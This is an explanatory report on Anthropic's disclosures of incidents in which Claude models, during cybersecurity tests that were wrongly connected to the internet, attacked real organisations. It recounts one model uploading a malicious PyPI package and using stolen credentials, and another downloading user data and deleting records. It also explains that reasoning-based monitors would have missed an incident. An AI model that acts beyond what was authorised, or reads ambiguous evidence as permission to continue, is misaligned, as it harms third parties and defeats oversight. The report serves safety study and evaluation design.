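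Unlike a simulated crash, a badly isolated test of a software agent can do real damage. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. In September, it added a fourth incident and a detailed analysis in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

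In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret piece of text. An outside company had built the test environments. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error left the environments connected to it. The instructions also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. The incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

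Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records.

In July, Anthropic had treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. It changed this view after rerunning the models from points partway through the transcripts with edited evidence. Stronger signs that the systems were real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model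 went ahead much less often. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue.

The Mythos 5 incident also exposed a weakness in using models as judges. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and they would have missed the incident because they judged from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. A rule about actions doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. For example, testers can forbid any connection to an address outside the test network, block such connections, and check the block before every run. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

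Finding out what had happened was also difficult. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident. A later search covered 481 million transcripts, and an initial scan selected 9.2 million of them for a model to review. This search found no further cases as serious as the four.

Anthropic then recreated the situation in an actual simulation, with a task that could not be solved using only the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. Its tests before release had never combined conflicting signs about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

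Testers can't fully isolate an agent when they need to know how it behaves online. In a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers deliberately gave it access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). For such tests, testers need a list of permitted systems and a monitor that can stop the agent before a command takes effect.
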